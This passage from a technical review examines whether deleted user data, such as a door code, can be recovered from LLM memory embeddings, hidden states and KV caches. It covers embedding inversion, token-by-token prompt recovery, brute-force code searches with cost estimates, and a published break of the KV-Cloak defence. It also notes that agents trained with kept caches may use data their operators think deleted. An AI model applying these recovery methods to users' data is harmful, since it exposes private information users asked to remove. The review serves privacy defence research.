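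Elaasar and Lopes tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
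| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are well below the 92% from 2023, but the attack was also much weaker, with at most five corrections and no beam search. With this attack, the rate for GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92% result, was only 14.8%. The newer models may therefore be at least as easy to invert as the older ones, and the results don't establish an upper limit on what a more patient attacker could recover.

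The health-related texts behind the 47.4% figure are requests to a chatbot that contain a word such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records. Many follow stock patterns ("What are the symptoms of..."), which probably helps the inverter fill in the rest. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the vector, so they can't tell how much of the recovery came from the vector and how much from the inverter's knowledge of common phrases. They trained each model only once, reported no margins of error, and did not measure how often the inverter recovered names or numbers.

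The inexact reconstructions mostly stayed on topic. In one example from the paper, a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as a question about its symptoms and treatment. Even without the exact wording, such a reconstruction could reveal what a user was worried about.

### An agent that can't answer and a vector that can be read

The model receives only the text of retrieved memories, not their vectors. If the text is gone, the model has no information about the door code and can't answer questions about it, however they are phrased. Tests that rely on the agent's replies, such as MRMMIA's questions or a search for a canary, would therefore indicate that the deletion succeeded. The leftover vector can still have a small effect on the agent without giving it the code. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) found that deleted records keep influencing which other records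 a search returns.

Someone with a copy of the database, however, can sometimes recover deleted information from its vectors. Chakraborttii and colleagues picked 50 deleted records that mentioned people, places or organisations found nowhere in the remaining data. Vec2Text recovered at least one of these names from 9 of the 50 records. The rate is modest, but the names could only have come from the deleted records' vectors.

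Memory notes are also well suited to this kind of attack because the facts a memory framework extracts are usually single sentences, well within the lengths at which Vec2Text works best. A long weekly summary would be harder to reconstruct word for word, though its subject would probably be no harder to recover. ZSinvert's token F1 stayed at around 50 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens.

An attacker may still be able to recover a short number that Vec2Text gets wrong. Suppose it returns "Alice's door code is 72400", where only the digits are wrong. The attacker can put each of the 100,000 possible codes into the sentence, run the encoder on every version, and see which vector is closest to the stolen one. At the price Morris and colleagues quoted in 2023, $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, this would cost about ten cents. The attack works only if the rest of the sentence is right or nearly right. A long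 random password has too many possible values to try, but door codes, birth dates and PINs have few enough.

### Adding noise to stored vectors

Morris and colleagues suggested adding a small amount of random noise to each entry of every vector. When the noise had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.01$, search quality on a standard set of tasks fell by 2%, while Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 80 to 10. Ten times as much noise made search useless. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern, but the attacker in both studies did not adjust for the noise.

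Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, explain why it disrupts Vec2Text so badly. If the attacker can query only the noisy version of the encoder, the difference that guides each correction becomes

$$\underbrace{z - \phi(\hat{x})}_{\text{error in the guess}} + \underbrace{\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2}_{\text{noise}},$$

where $z$ is the clean target vector and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the noise on the target and on the guess. As the guess improves, the error shrinks and the noise stays the same size, until the corrector is mostly chasing noise.

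They address this by cleaning both vectors before comparing them, using a denoising model trained only on noisy vectors. The training relies on a statistical formula that estimates the model's error from the noisy data and the noise level. At $\sigma = 0.01$, this method scored 49 BLEU on GTR-base, compared with 19 for a version of Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors. Vec2Text scored 63 in the same test without noise. Zhang and colleagues had already reported that ZSinvert works about as well at $\sigma = 0.01$ as at $\sigma = 0.001$. But Wang and colleagues got a BLEU score of only about 1 from ZSinvert, so it may recover the subject of the text behind a noisy vector but not much of the wording.

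Noise of this size may not stop the search through door codes either. It moves a 768-number vector by about 0.28 in total, but by only about 0.01 along the line between any two candidates. If the vectors of the right code and a wrong one are a distance $D$ apart, the wrong one looks closer with probability

$$\Phi_N\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $D = 0.1$, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine similarity of 0.995, this is about 3 in 10 million. The right code would then beat all 99,999 others about 97% of the time. At $D = 0.05$, some 600 wrong codes would look closer than the right one, which still narrows the search considerably. The result depends on how far apart a real encoder places sentences that differ by a digit or two, which somebody would have to measure.

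### Compression and secret keys

Many databases round vectors to save space, a step called quantization. In tests by Seputis and colleagues, storing each number in 8 bits left search almost unchanged but cut Vec2Text's BLEU scores from 36–63 to 16–27. They warn that an attacker could train on rounded vectors, much as Wang and colleagues later did with noisy ones. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that rounding gave much less protection, with 8-bit vectors of Wikipedia articles preserving 93% of the reconstruction quality. Their reconstructions were rough even without rounding, so the two results may be compatible if rounding mainly destroys exact wording.

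Applying a secret transformation to stored vectors protects the text only while the transformation stays secret. Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated the vectors with a random matrix, which made reconstructions about as poor as those Vec2Text produces from pure noise. Reversing the rotation restored the original quality, and an attacker inside the server can probably find the matrix in its configuration files. Multiplying the vectors by a secret number is weaker still, because rescaling every vector to length 1 undoes it (*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, 2026).

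### Dropping or recomputing the vector

All of these defences try to make vectors harder to read while keeping them useful for search. A deleted note doesn't need to be searchable, so the system can remove its vector completely, or encrypt it and destroy the key, which reduced recovery to zero in tests by Chakraborttii and colleagues.

Sometimes only part of a note must be deleted. If Alice's weekly summary mentions her door code between a dentist's appointment and a birthday, the system can cut the code, run the encoder on the remaining text and overwrite the old vector. The new vector depends only on the edited text, so it can reveal nothing about the code that the edited text doesn't. This means encoding only one note, which is far less work than reprocessing the long suffix of a conversation. But if the edited summary still says that Alice changed her door code on Monday, the new vector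 will encode that too.

The system has to do this for every note that contains the code, because each note has its own vector. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving vectors the same access controls and retention periods as the text they came from. Under that policy, a deletion request for the text also requires deleting its vector, including any backup copies, which would be just as easy to invert.

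## Prompts recovered from hidden states and the KV cache

A memory embedding represents a whole note with perhaps 768 numbers, while the KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, holds 65,536 numbers for every token of the conversation. Somebody who copies the cache, or the hidden states it is computed from, can often recover the exact text. After a deletion, how much they can recover depends on whether the deleted message's own vectors remain or only those of the suffix.

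### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Language models don't look injective, because attention averages many tokens into one vector and other steps discard information such as a vector's length. Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard transformers almost surely are. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final hidden state of the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one,

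$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Two conversations that differ only in Alice's door code therefore end in different hidden states, even if the code came a thousand tokens earlier.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The model uses causal attention and has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- All its components are real-analytic, which means very smooth: near any point, a power series describes them exactly. The common activation function GELU qualifies.
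- The initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The argument starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

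A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, weights that simply pass that token's embedding through are enough. If they differ earlier, one attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state.

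Training has zero probability of moving the weights into the zero-volume set where two given prompts produce the same hidden state. A gradient step is locally reversible except on another set with no volume, so it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Since there are finitely many prompts, the probability that any pair of them shares a hidden state is also zero.

Someone would have to build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. A bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states. Two states could differ only in the fortieth decimal place, and a computer would round them to the same numbers.

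Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for such collisions in real models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, while the collision threshold was 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Neither test targeted prompts that differ only in a few digits far from the end, whose last-token states could be much closer together.

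### SipIt, one token at a time

The theorem implies that the text is recoverable but doesn't supply a method. For that, Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. Causal attention lets it work from left to right. If Alice's message begins "My new door code", and for simplicity nothing precedes it, SipIt works as follows:

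1. Run the model on one candidate token after another until the result matches the first observed state. The match is "My".
2. Keep "My", try candidates for the second token, and compare each result with the second observed state. The match is "new".
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the message.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, SipIt needs at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials, although there are $|\mathcal{V}|^T$ possible texts. With 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about a million trials instead of $10^{94}$. To save time, SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

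SipIt still finds the right token if the error in the observed state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates. It needs this tolerance because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

| Model | Prompts | Tokens recovered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, weights rounded to 4 bits | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
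| Llama-3.1-8B, weights rounded to 4 bits | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

Trying tokens in random order also recovered every GPT-2 prompt, but took 3,890 seconds on average. On the two larger models, SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. A tenth of the GPT-2 prompts were random tokens, so SipIt doesn't need text that makes sense. A random door code should therefore be no safer than an ordinary sentence.

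Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, independently confirmed the result on GPT-2 Small. They ran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts and recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own, slower method recovered up to 97.5% of prompts. It recovered content words almost perfectly, and its errors were mostly in common function words. They also found that an attacker can detect a mistake without seeing the original prompt, because a wrong token produces hidden states that no longer match the observed ones.

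Larger models offer little protection. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues used a similar method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the layer, they recovered 99.7% to 100% of 1,000 prompts exactly, typically in about two minutes each. The prompts were up to 50 tokens long. Longer texts are also at risk. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, by Dong, Meng and colleagues, reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation from a middle layer of Llama-3, with a token F1 of 87 out of 100.

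Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a system that stores hidden states is in effect storing the user's text, and that the same data-protection obligations should apply to both. If Alice deletes her message but a copy of its hidden states remains, the system is in effect still storing her message.

### When only the suffix remains

All these methods need the states of the message itself. But the theorem still applies if software has removed the states of Alice's 12-token message and kept those of the 588 tokens after it. When the model processed the first of those 588 tokens, that token was the last one so far, so its final state differs for every possible message before it. If an attacker knows the rest of the conversation, only one message fits that state exactly.

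The theorem is about hidden states, but a similar argument should apply to the cached keys and values, except in the first layer, which computes them before attention has mixed in any information from the message.

Finding the right message is much harder than before, because no remaining state depends on its first token alone. The attacker can't confirm "My" before moving on to "new", so she has to guess the whole message and check it against the suffix. For $n$ missing tokens there are $|\mathcal{V}|^n$ possibilities. In *Cascade* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues calculated that recovering a gap of five tokens in Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, would require up to about $10^{27}$ runs of the model. They expect gaps of three or more tokens to be impractical to recover.

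A door code is different because, as with a leftover embedding, an attacker who knows or can guess the rest of the message has only 100,000 codes to try. The two-minute attack on 50-token prompts tried about 100 candidates per token, or roughly 42 per second. The table applies that rate to different deletions.

| What the attacker doesn't know | Candidates | Time at 42 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Five digits | $10^5$ | 40 minutes |
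| Five digits, and which of 1,000 phrasings Alice used | $10^8$ | 4 weeks |
| Any 5 tokens | $10^{27}$ | $10^{18}$ years |
| Any 12 tokens | $10^{65}$ | $10^{56}$ years |
| Any 100-token paragraph | $10^{541}$ | $10^{532}$ years |

These times are rough, since each guess may require running the model on several tokens. A thousand processors would cut the search for the code to a few seconds, or to about 40 minutes with 1,000 phrasings, but the search for the paragraph would still be impractically long. Real paragraphs are more predictable than random tokens, but even if a language model could narrow every position down to ten plausible tokens, a 100-token paragraph would still have $10^{100}$ candidates.

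So the suffix can determine a deleted paragraph in principle, even though nobody can find it by searching. A search can find a short code from a known set if the suffix states differ enough between codes to tell the right one from the wrong ones. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) compared prompts that differed only in their fourth token, "dog" or "cat". The states at that position differed substantially more than those at the next four. If the differences in the suffix are smaller than the rounding errors, the search will fail even with only 100,000 candidates. Comparing many suffix tokens at once should help the attacker. Later work with passcodes measured how much of a code survives in the suffix.

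### Approximate recovery without a search

An exhaustive search would have to try up to $|\mathcal{V}|^n$ prompts, but there is no proof that an attacker has to search this way. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm for recovering a prompt from its last state alone. A trained decoder can already recover some of the text from one state without any search.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert the hidden state of a text's last token into input for a second language model, which then tries to reconstruct the text. The method recovered about half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. The word-overlap score, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. With a smaller model, word overlap was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, but the topic score was still at least 0.68. When they paired hidden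 states with unrelated texts as a control, performance collapsed, so the decoder was not just producing typical Wikipedia sentences.

Specific details were less reliable. On clinical summaries generated by a language model from a public dataset, the decoder sometimes produced false patient attributes, including an implausible body mass index. As with inverted embeddings, an attacker might therefore learn the topic of Alice's message but not the digits. Knowing the topic could still help the attacker guess the phrasing, which would make it easier to search for the digits. Zhao and colleagues decoded whole texts from the state at the end of each text. In Alice's case, the remaining states come after her message and also encode the rest of the conversation, but an attacker could combine hundreds of them.

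### Which caches allowed reconstruction

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who is a service provider or cloud operator with access to both the KV cache and the model's weights. Caches can take up many gigabytes, so services often move them out of the processor's protected memory and store them unencrypted. If an old cache entry for Alice's message stays in that storage, an operator could read it until it expires.

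The study tested three ways of reconstructing 1,000 real chat prompts from the caches of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One reverses the calculation that produced the keys and values. Another compares the cache with vectors computed from candidate texts, much as SipIt does with hidden states. The third has the model continue from the stolen cache and repeat what it can. The table gives BERTScores for attackers who had the right weights. On this measure of similarity, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score below about 0.1.

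| Approach | Part of the cache used | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the calculation | First layer | 1.00 for two models, 0.06 to 0.23 for three others |
| Comparing candidates | Any one layer | 0.45 to 0.92 |
| Comparing candidates, after studying the model's typical distances | Any one layer | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Letting the model continue | All layers | 0.42 to 0.77 |

Architecture mattered mainly for the first approach. In older models such as LLaMA-7B, keys and values are as long as the hidden state, so the calculation is reversible. Most newer models use shorter keys and values to save memory, which usually makes it impossible to calculate the hidden state from them, though LLaMA-3.2-1B was an exception. Beyond the first layer, reversing the calculation failed for every model.

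Comparing candidates avoids this problem because it only runs the model forwards. It also partly worked when the attacker had only the public base version of a fine-tuned model. In that test, the improved version of the method scored 0.89 on the first layer, 0.26 on a middle layer and 0.76 on the last. Every approach failed when the attacker used the weights of a separately trained model.

Since one layer can be enough, deleting a message's cache entries from only some layers gives little protection. Deleting them from all layers would stop the token-by-token comparison at the gap, as it stops SipIt. Letting the model continue doesn't require an unbroken sequence, and Luo and colleagues argue that this method still works when software has dropped some cache entries to save memory, because the remaining entries usually preserve the gist. That is closer to Alice's situation, although such software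 drops entries to save space rather than to remove a particular secret.

Ordinary users can't read the cache, but on services that share it between customers, a faster response can reveal that another customer's prompt contained the same text. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that excludes sensitive tokens from sharing. In tests, an attacker could still infer the exact sensitive text in 2.2% of cases. The attacker did this using only the context in the shared tokens, just as an identical model that had never seen the sensitive text could sometimes guess it correctly.

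### KV-Cloak and its limits

Luo and colleagues also proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block of the cache, typically 16 tokens, with secret matrices and a new random shuffle of the rows. The serving system can undo the scrambling. To save time, part of the work is built into the model's weights in advance.

With KV-Cloak in place, all three approaches produced text no closer to the original than random text. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't change, and those on a reading test changed by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding random noise to the cache worked much worse. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it cut the reading score from 0.457 to 0.258 and still left the prompts almost fully recoverable.

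KV-Cloak added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of prefill time. Standard encryption took about 3,000 milliseconds in the same unoptimised test. The secret matrices for Llama-3.1-8B take up only 898 kilobytes, so they can stay in protected hardware. The scheme's security depends on keeping them secret, and Luo and colleagues left finding an efficient way to replace them regularly to future work.

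In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who can submit prompts and read the protected cache can defeat KV-Cloak when it reuses its secrets across requests. They recovered all the tokens in each block, though not their order, for 3,000 real prompts. Given 100 possible values for a password, card number or other sensitive value, they picked the right one 97.5% of the time. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. Changing KV-Cloak's secrets stops attackers from applying what they learned from one set to requests protected by another, but Yi and colleagues propose replacing the scrambling with authenticated encryption, which also detects tampering.

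Even a secure version of KV-Cloak wouldn't delete anything. The model's attention gives the same results with or without it, so any influence Alice's message had on the suffix would still affect the assistant's answers. Destroying the secret matrices would make her cached conversation unreadable, but it would do the same to the conversations of every other user whose cache they protect.

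## A passcode read from the cache after its source block was removed

Memento, a method from Microsoft Research, deletes text from a model's KV cache several times during a single answer but keeps the entries for the tokens that followed that text. Alice's assistant would be in a similar state if software evicted her message and left the rest of the conversation in the cache. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put a random five-digit passcode into some of the text before it was deleted, then measured how much of the passcode a probe could recover from the remaining entries.

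### How Memento removes a block

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, often for tens of thousands of tokens, and every token adds to the cache. A model with Memento training divides this reasoning into blocks and writes a short summary, or memento, after each one. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. Once a summary is complete, the serving software deletes the block's keys and values from memory. The model can then attend only to the original problem, the summaries so far and the block it is writing. On three of the four models in the main evaluation, this cut the cache's peak size to between a third and a half of its usual size.

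The model writes each summary while the block is still in the cache, so information can leave the block in two ways. The text channel is the summary's words, which a person can read and search. The cache channel is the keys and values computed for those words, and these depend on everything in the block. If a summary says only that Alice changed her door code, the cache channel might still contain the digits.

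In practice, the summary text would often contain the deleted information too. The language model that wrote the training summaries was told to keep everything later reasoning might need. A second model scored each summary out of ten, with up to two points for preserving numbers. A test of the cache channel therefore needs summaries whose text reveals nothing about the deleted information.

### Recomputing the summaries without their blocks

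Kontonis and colleagues first measured how much the cache channel matters to the model's answers. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B with Memento training, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In the normal condition, the software kept each summary's original entries. In the restart condition, it replaced them:

1. The model writes a summary with the block in view, as usual.
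2. The software discards the whole cache and runs prefill on the problem and the summaries so far, without any of the blocks.
3. The model continues from the new entries.

This is full recomputation, repeated after every block. It replaces the keys and values of the existing summaries but not their words. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The later blocks and summaries could differ between conditions because the model wrote them from different states, so the 15.3-point gap reflects the effect of many recomputations over a whole solution.

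The normal figure averages 64 attempts at each problem, and the restart figure averages 8. The restart figure, based on 240 attempts in total, has a standard error of at most 3.2 points, compared with about 1.1 for the normal figure. The gap between them is about 4.5 times the combined standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also well outside the margin of about 5 points that *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found when comparing two models on a single set of 30 competition problems.

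A more serious complication is that during the last stage of training, the model always worked with summary entries computed with the block in view, never with recomputed ones. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the unfamiliar form of the recomputed entries rather than from the information they lack. Training a second copy of the model on recomputed entries and comparing the copies would separate the two effects.

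Nobody has run that test on Memento, but related experiments suggest that training makes a large difference. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) describes models that can continue either from their full reasoning or from the text of their summaries alone. The summary-only mode was about 42 points behind on one model and 27 on another when reinforcement learning began, but the gap closed during training. In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026) trained separate agents with kept and recomputed caches. On two collections of text-based games, the agents with kept caches did about as well or better. On 500 software bugs, an agent with a kept cache fixed 52.7% and one with a recomputed cache fixed 53.4%, although the two dropped different parts of their history.

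The 15 points therefore probably measure how much this model relied on the cache channel. A model trained without it might have lost much less. *Accordion-Thinking* attributes its closed gap to better summaries, which kept more of the essential reasoning. Better summaries could make a door code harder to delete, because a model that depends on text alone may be more likely to write the digits down.

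### Searching the summaries for a passcode

The drop in accuracy doesn't show what information the entries contain. To find out, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of reasoning that the model had already written for 2025 AIME problems. They then ran the model over the edited text, hiding each block from everything after its summary, as in normal use. The summaries came from the original reasoning, so their text was unrelated to the passcode, and any sign of it would have to come through the cache channel.

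They made 15,000 such samples for each of two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and saved the keys and values of the summary tokens at the fourth layer and the last. A small neural network then learned to predict the five digits from these vectors. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers ran it on three summaries:

- **Direct:** the summary of the second block, which the model processed with the passcode in view.
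- **Masked:** the summary of the third block, which the model processed after the second block had gone.
- **Control:** the summary of the first block, which comes before the passcode and can't depend on it.

On the control summary, the probe did no better than guessing, at about 10% per digit. The table gives its accuracy on the others.

| Layers given to the probe | 8B, direct | 8B, masked | 32B, direct | 32B, masked |
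|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 51.6% | 10.8% | 53.8% | 12.8% |
| Last | 64.9% | 26.5% | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Both | 65.2% | 26.7% | 71.2% | 23.0% |

The direct results show that a summary's cache entries can hold information that is not in its text. The probe identified about two thirds of the passcode's digits, even though the passcode was irrelevant to both the maths problem and the summary.

The masked results matter more for deletion. Suppose Alice's assistant deleted both her message and the summary it wrote right after it. The next summary's cache entries could still carry some information about her code, even though the model computed them without the message in the cache. The probe covered only two of the smaller model's 36 layers and two of the larger model's 64, so an attacker with access to every layer might recover more.

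### The route to a later summary

The passcode reached the third summary through the second:

1. While the second block is still in the cache, the tokens of its summary attend to the passcode, and their hidden states absorb some information about the digits.
2. The software deletes the block but keeps the summary's keys and values.
3. The tokens of the third summary attend to the second summary and absorb some of that information in turn. They can also pick it up from the third block, which the model processed with the second summary in view.

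The two attention steps have to happen in different layers. Information from the passcode can enter the second summary's keys and values in the second layer at the earliest, and the third summary's in the third layer. That leaves few layers for it to accumulate by the fourth, which fits the masked scores of 10.8% and 12.8% there. The direct case needs only one step, and its score was already above 50% at the fourth layer.

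Memento never deletes a summary during an answer, so the tenth summary can attend to the second as easily as the third can. Passing on the passcode therefore never takes more than two attention steps, however many blocks have been removed. If a system also removed old summaries, the information would have to pass through a chain of later ones, and some of it could be lost at each step.

Kontonis and colleagues studied the effect of distance in a much smaller transformer, with four layers and 810,000 parameters. Its input was a sequence of ten blocks, each with five random digits followed by a running total. A probe on the last layer identified 26.2% of a block's digits at the next block's summary and 21.4% at the one after that. Accuracy then declined slowly to about 13% at seven blocks. (The main text gives 24.9% for the masked condition, without naming a layer.) Information can reach any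 later summary in two steps, so the decline probably means that later summaries draw less on any one of the many earlier ones.

The running totals in the visible text contain some information about the digits. Anyone who knows the sum of five random digits can guess each digit correctly 16% of the time, so the text could explain the result at seven blocks, but not the results at one or two blocks.

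The probe's accuracy on the small model stayed between 17% and 19% at different stages of training, while the model's accuracy on its own task rose from 77% to 95%. Kontonis and colleagues concluded that the cache channel comes from the architecture and that the model doesn't have to learn it. The evidence is limited because the comparison started with a model that was already fairly good at the task, and 17% is close to what the totals alone could give. However, the channel's existence doesn't depend on the experiment, because it follows from how causal attention works. In *Memento*, a blog post about the project, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues call the persistence of deleted blocks "architecturally unavoidable", though this is true only as long as the software keeps the summaries' original entries.

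### From single digits to the whole code

An accuracy of 26.7% per digit is far above chance, but a door opens only when all five digits are right. Kontonis and colleagues report the average over digits and not how often the probe got a whole passcode. If the probe's errors on different digits are independent, and $a$ is its accuracy on each, the probability of getting the whole code is

$$P(\text{all five right}) = a^5.$$

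| Summary | Accuracy per digit | Whole code, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, direct | 71.2% | 18% |
| 8B, direct | 65.2% | 12% |
| 8B, masked | 26.7% | 0.14% |
| 32B, masked | 23.0% | 0.06% |
| Guessing | 10% | 0.001% |

On this assumption, a thief with the 8B model's third summary would have about a 1 in 740 chance of getting the code on the first try. That is more than a hundred times better than guessing at random, but for most purposes it doesn't count as recovering the code.

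The errors may not be independent. If the entries revealed the complete code in 19% of cases and nothing in the rest, the average accuracy per digit would still be about 27%. Nothing in the published results suggests such an extreme pattern, but only the recovery rate for whole codes could rule it out, so anyone repeating the experiment should report that rate.

The average does set a minimum on the amount of information in the entries. For a random digit, a result called Fano's inequality gives

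$$I \ge \log_2 10 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 9,$$

where $H(a)$ is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability $a$. At 26.7% this comes to 0.16 bits per digit, or 0.8 bits for the whole code, out of a possible 16.6. That is worth about as much as ruling out 43,000 of the 100,000 possible codes. For the 8B model's direct summary the minimum is 6.4 bits, equivalent to cutting the list to about 1,200.

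The true amount could be much higher, because the probe had to learn from thousands of different texts how a passcode affects the cache entries. An attacker with the model's weights and the rest of the conversation could instead try all 100,000 codes, as in the search for a code missing before a suffix. Kontonis and colleagues did not try this search, but the probe's success shows that at least some differences between codes are large enough to detect two attention steps away.

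### What the model itself can repeat

Kontonis and colleagues did not ask the model to state the passcode. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) compared what a probe can read with what the model can answer, using models with no special training. They removed one event from the cache but kept the entries for a later event, which the model had computed while the first was still in context. They then asked the model about the removed information. Qwen3-8B could often still give a simple state such as "online" or "offline", but it never gave a three-digit number correctly in 192 attempts.

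Some information about the number still remained. Across three models, probes identified its first digit 45% to 76% of the time and determined with 93% to 97% accuracy whether it was above 500. When the models were asked whether the number was above 500, they answered correctly only 42% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance.

Cai and Cai also looked for usable traces in real long conversations and found none. They withheld the turns that stated a fact but kept the cache entries for later turns on the same subject, which had been computed while the fact was still in context. These entries helped the model no more than entries computed from the later turns alone. Cai and Cai got their positive results from short texts they had written for the purpose, so an untrained assistant may gain much less from the entries left over from an ordinary conversation.

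Training can change that. Penaloza and colleagues assigned a model one of five fruits, had it write a sequence of numbers, deleted the assignment from the cache, and then asked it to pick its fruit from a list. The only remaining link to the fruit was in the cache entries for the numbers, because the text was the same kind of counting whatever the fruit. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model answered correctly up to 100% of the time when it had written enough numbers, but it was unreliable with only 16 or 32 tokens of them. The skill also carried over to actors' names, which were not used in the training.

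Identifying one fruit out of five takes only 2.3 bits of information, far less than reciting a door code would. But developers have a good reason to train agents with kept caches, because in the same study this made training up to 11 times faster than recomputing them. An agent trained this way may learn to use information that its operators think they have deleted, even if no one intended it to.

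### Restarting from text, and compressing into learned tokens

Memento is a compromise between two other ways of shortening a model's reasoning. Some methods, including InftyThink and *Accordion-Thinking*, discard the cache after each stretch of reasoning and restart from a written summary. Kontonis and colleagues considered doing the same, which would have spared them from modifying their serving software, but they were concerned that the old cache entries might hold something useful. Restarting has an advantage for deletion because anything left of Alice's code must then be in the summary's text, not the cache.

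Other methods don't use a written summary. AbridgeKV, by Cai and colleagues, divides a model's reasoning into blocks of 512 tokens. At the end of each block, the model processes a set of pause tokens, which have no text of their own, and it is trained to store in their keys and values the information it will need for later reasoning. The software then removes the block's own entries from the cache and keeps, on average, 128 pause-token entries per layer in their place. On 446 competition problems, this model scored 43.0%, compared with 43.8% for one that kept its full cache.

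Cai and colleagues tested what these entries hold by inserting a sentence that defined a random four-digit number into one block and asking for the number later. The model produced all four digits in 73% of 372 cases, compared with 98% when it had the full cache. Its accuracy was as high after eight further blocks as after one. Assuming independent errors, Memento's probe would recover only about 12% to 18% of whole passcodes from a direct summary, even with a network trained specifically to find them. The comparison is rough because the codes differ in length and the summaries in size, but a higher rate is expected for AbridgeKV, which trains its entries to preserve a block's content, whereas Memento's model didn't need the passcode to solve the problem.

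Information is harder to delete from learned pause tokens than from a reasoning transcript. An operator can search the transcript for a door code, but can't read the pause tokens to see whether they contain it. Removing only the code from them would mean editing vectors that mix it with the rest of the block. In the same experiment, removing all of a block's pause-token entries reduced recall of the code to zero, but it also removed everything else the model had kept from those 512 tokens.

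Even then, a trace could remain. The model computes each new set of pause-token entries while attending to the earlier sets, so information can pass from one set to the next, as in Memento. The zero shows that the model could not produce the number from the later entries, but Cai and colleagues did not report probing those entries. *HybridThinker* (2026), which also compresses reasoning into learned memory tokens, may leave a more direct trace. It keeps the original entries of each reasoning step for a few more steps. If the next memory tokens can attend to those entries during that time, the information can reach the tokens in one attention step.

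## Editing or erasing a span in the cache while keeping what followed

Memento removes text from the cache once the model has summarised it. An operator may instead need to change or delete one item, because a fact is out of date or because Alice has withdrawn her message. The approach that takes the least computation is to edit that item's cache entries and keep all the later ones. When Li edited the order status this way in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, the model kept acting on the old value.

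### The order-status experiment

The agent may cancel only "pending" orders, so it should refuse once the status changes to "shipped". Li compared four versions of the cache at the point where the model chooses what to do:

- **Stale:** the model processed the whole prompt with the old status.
- **Field only:** the software replaces the keys and values of the status itself and keeps the rest.
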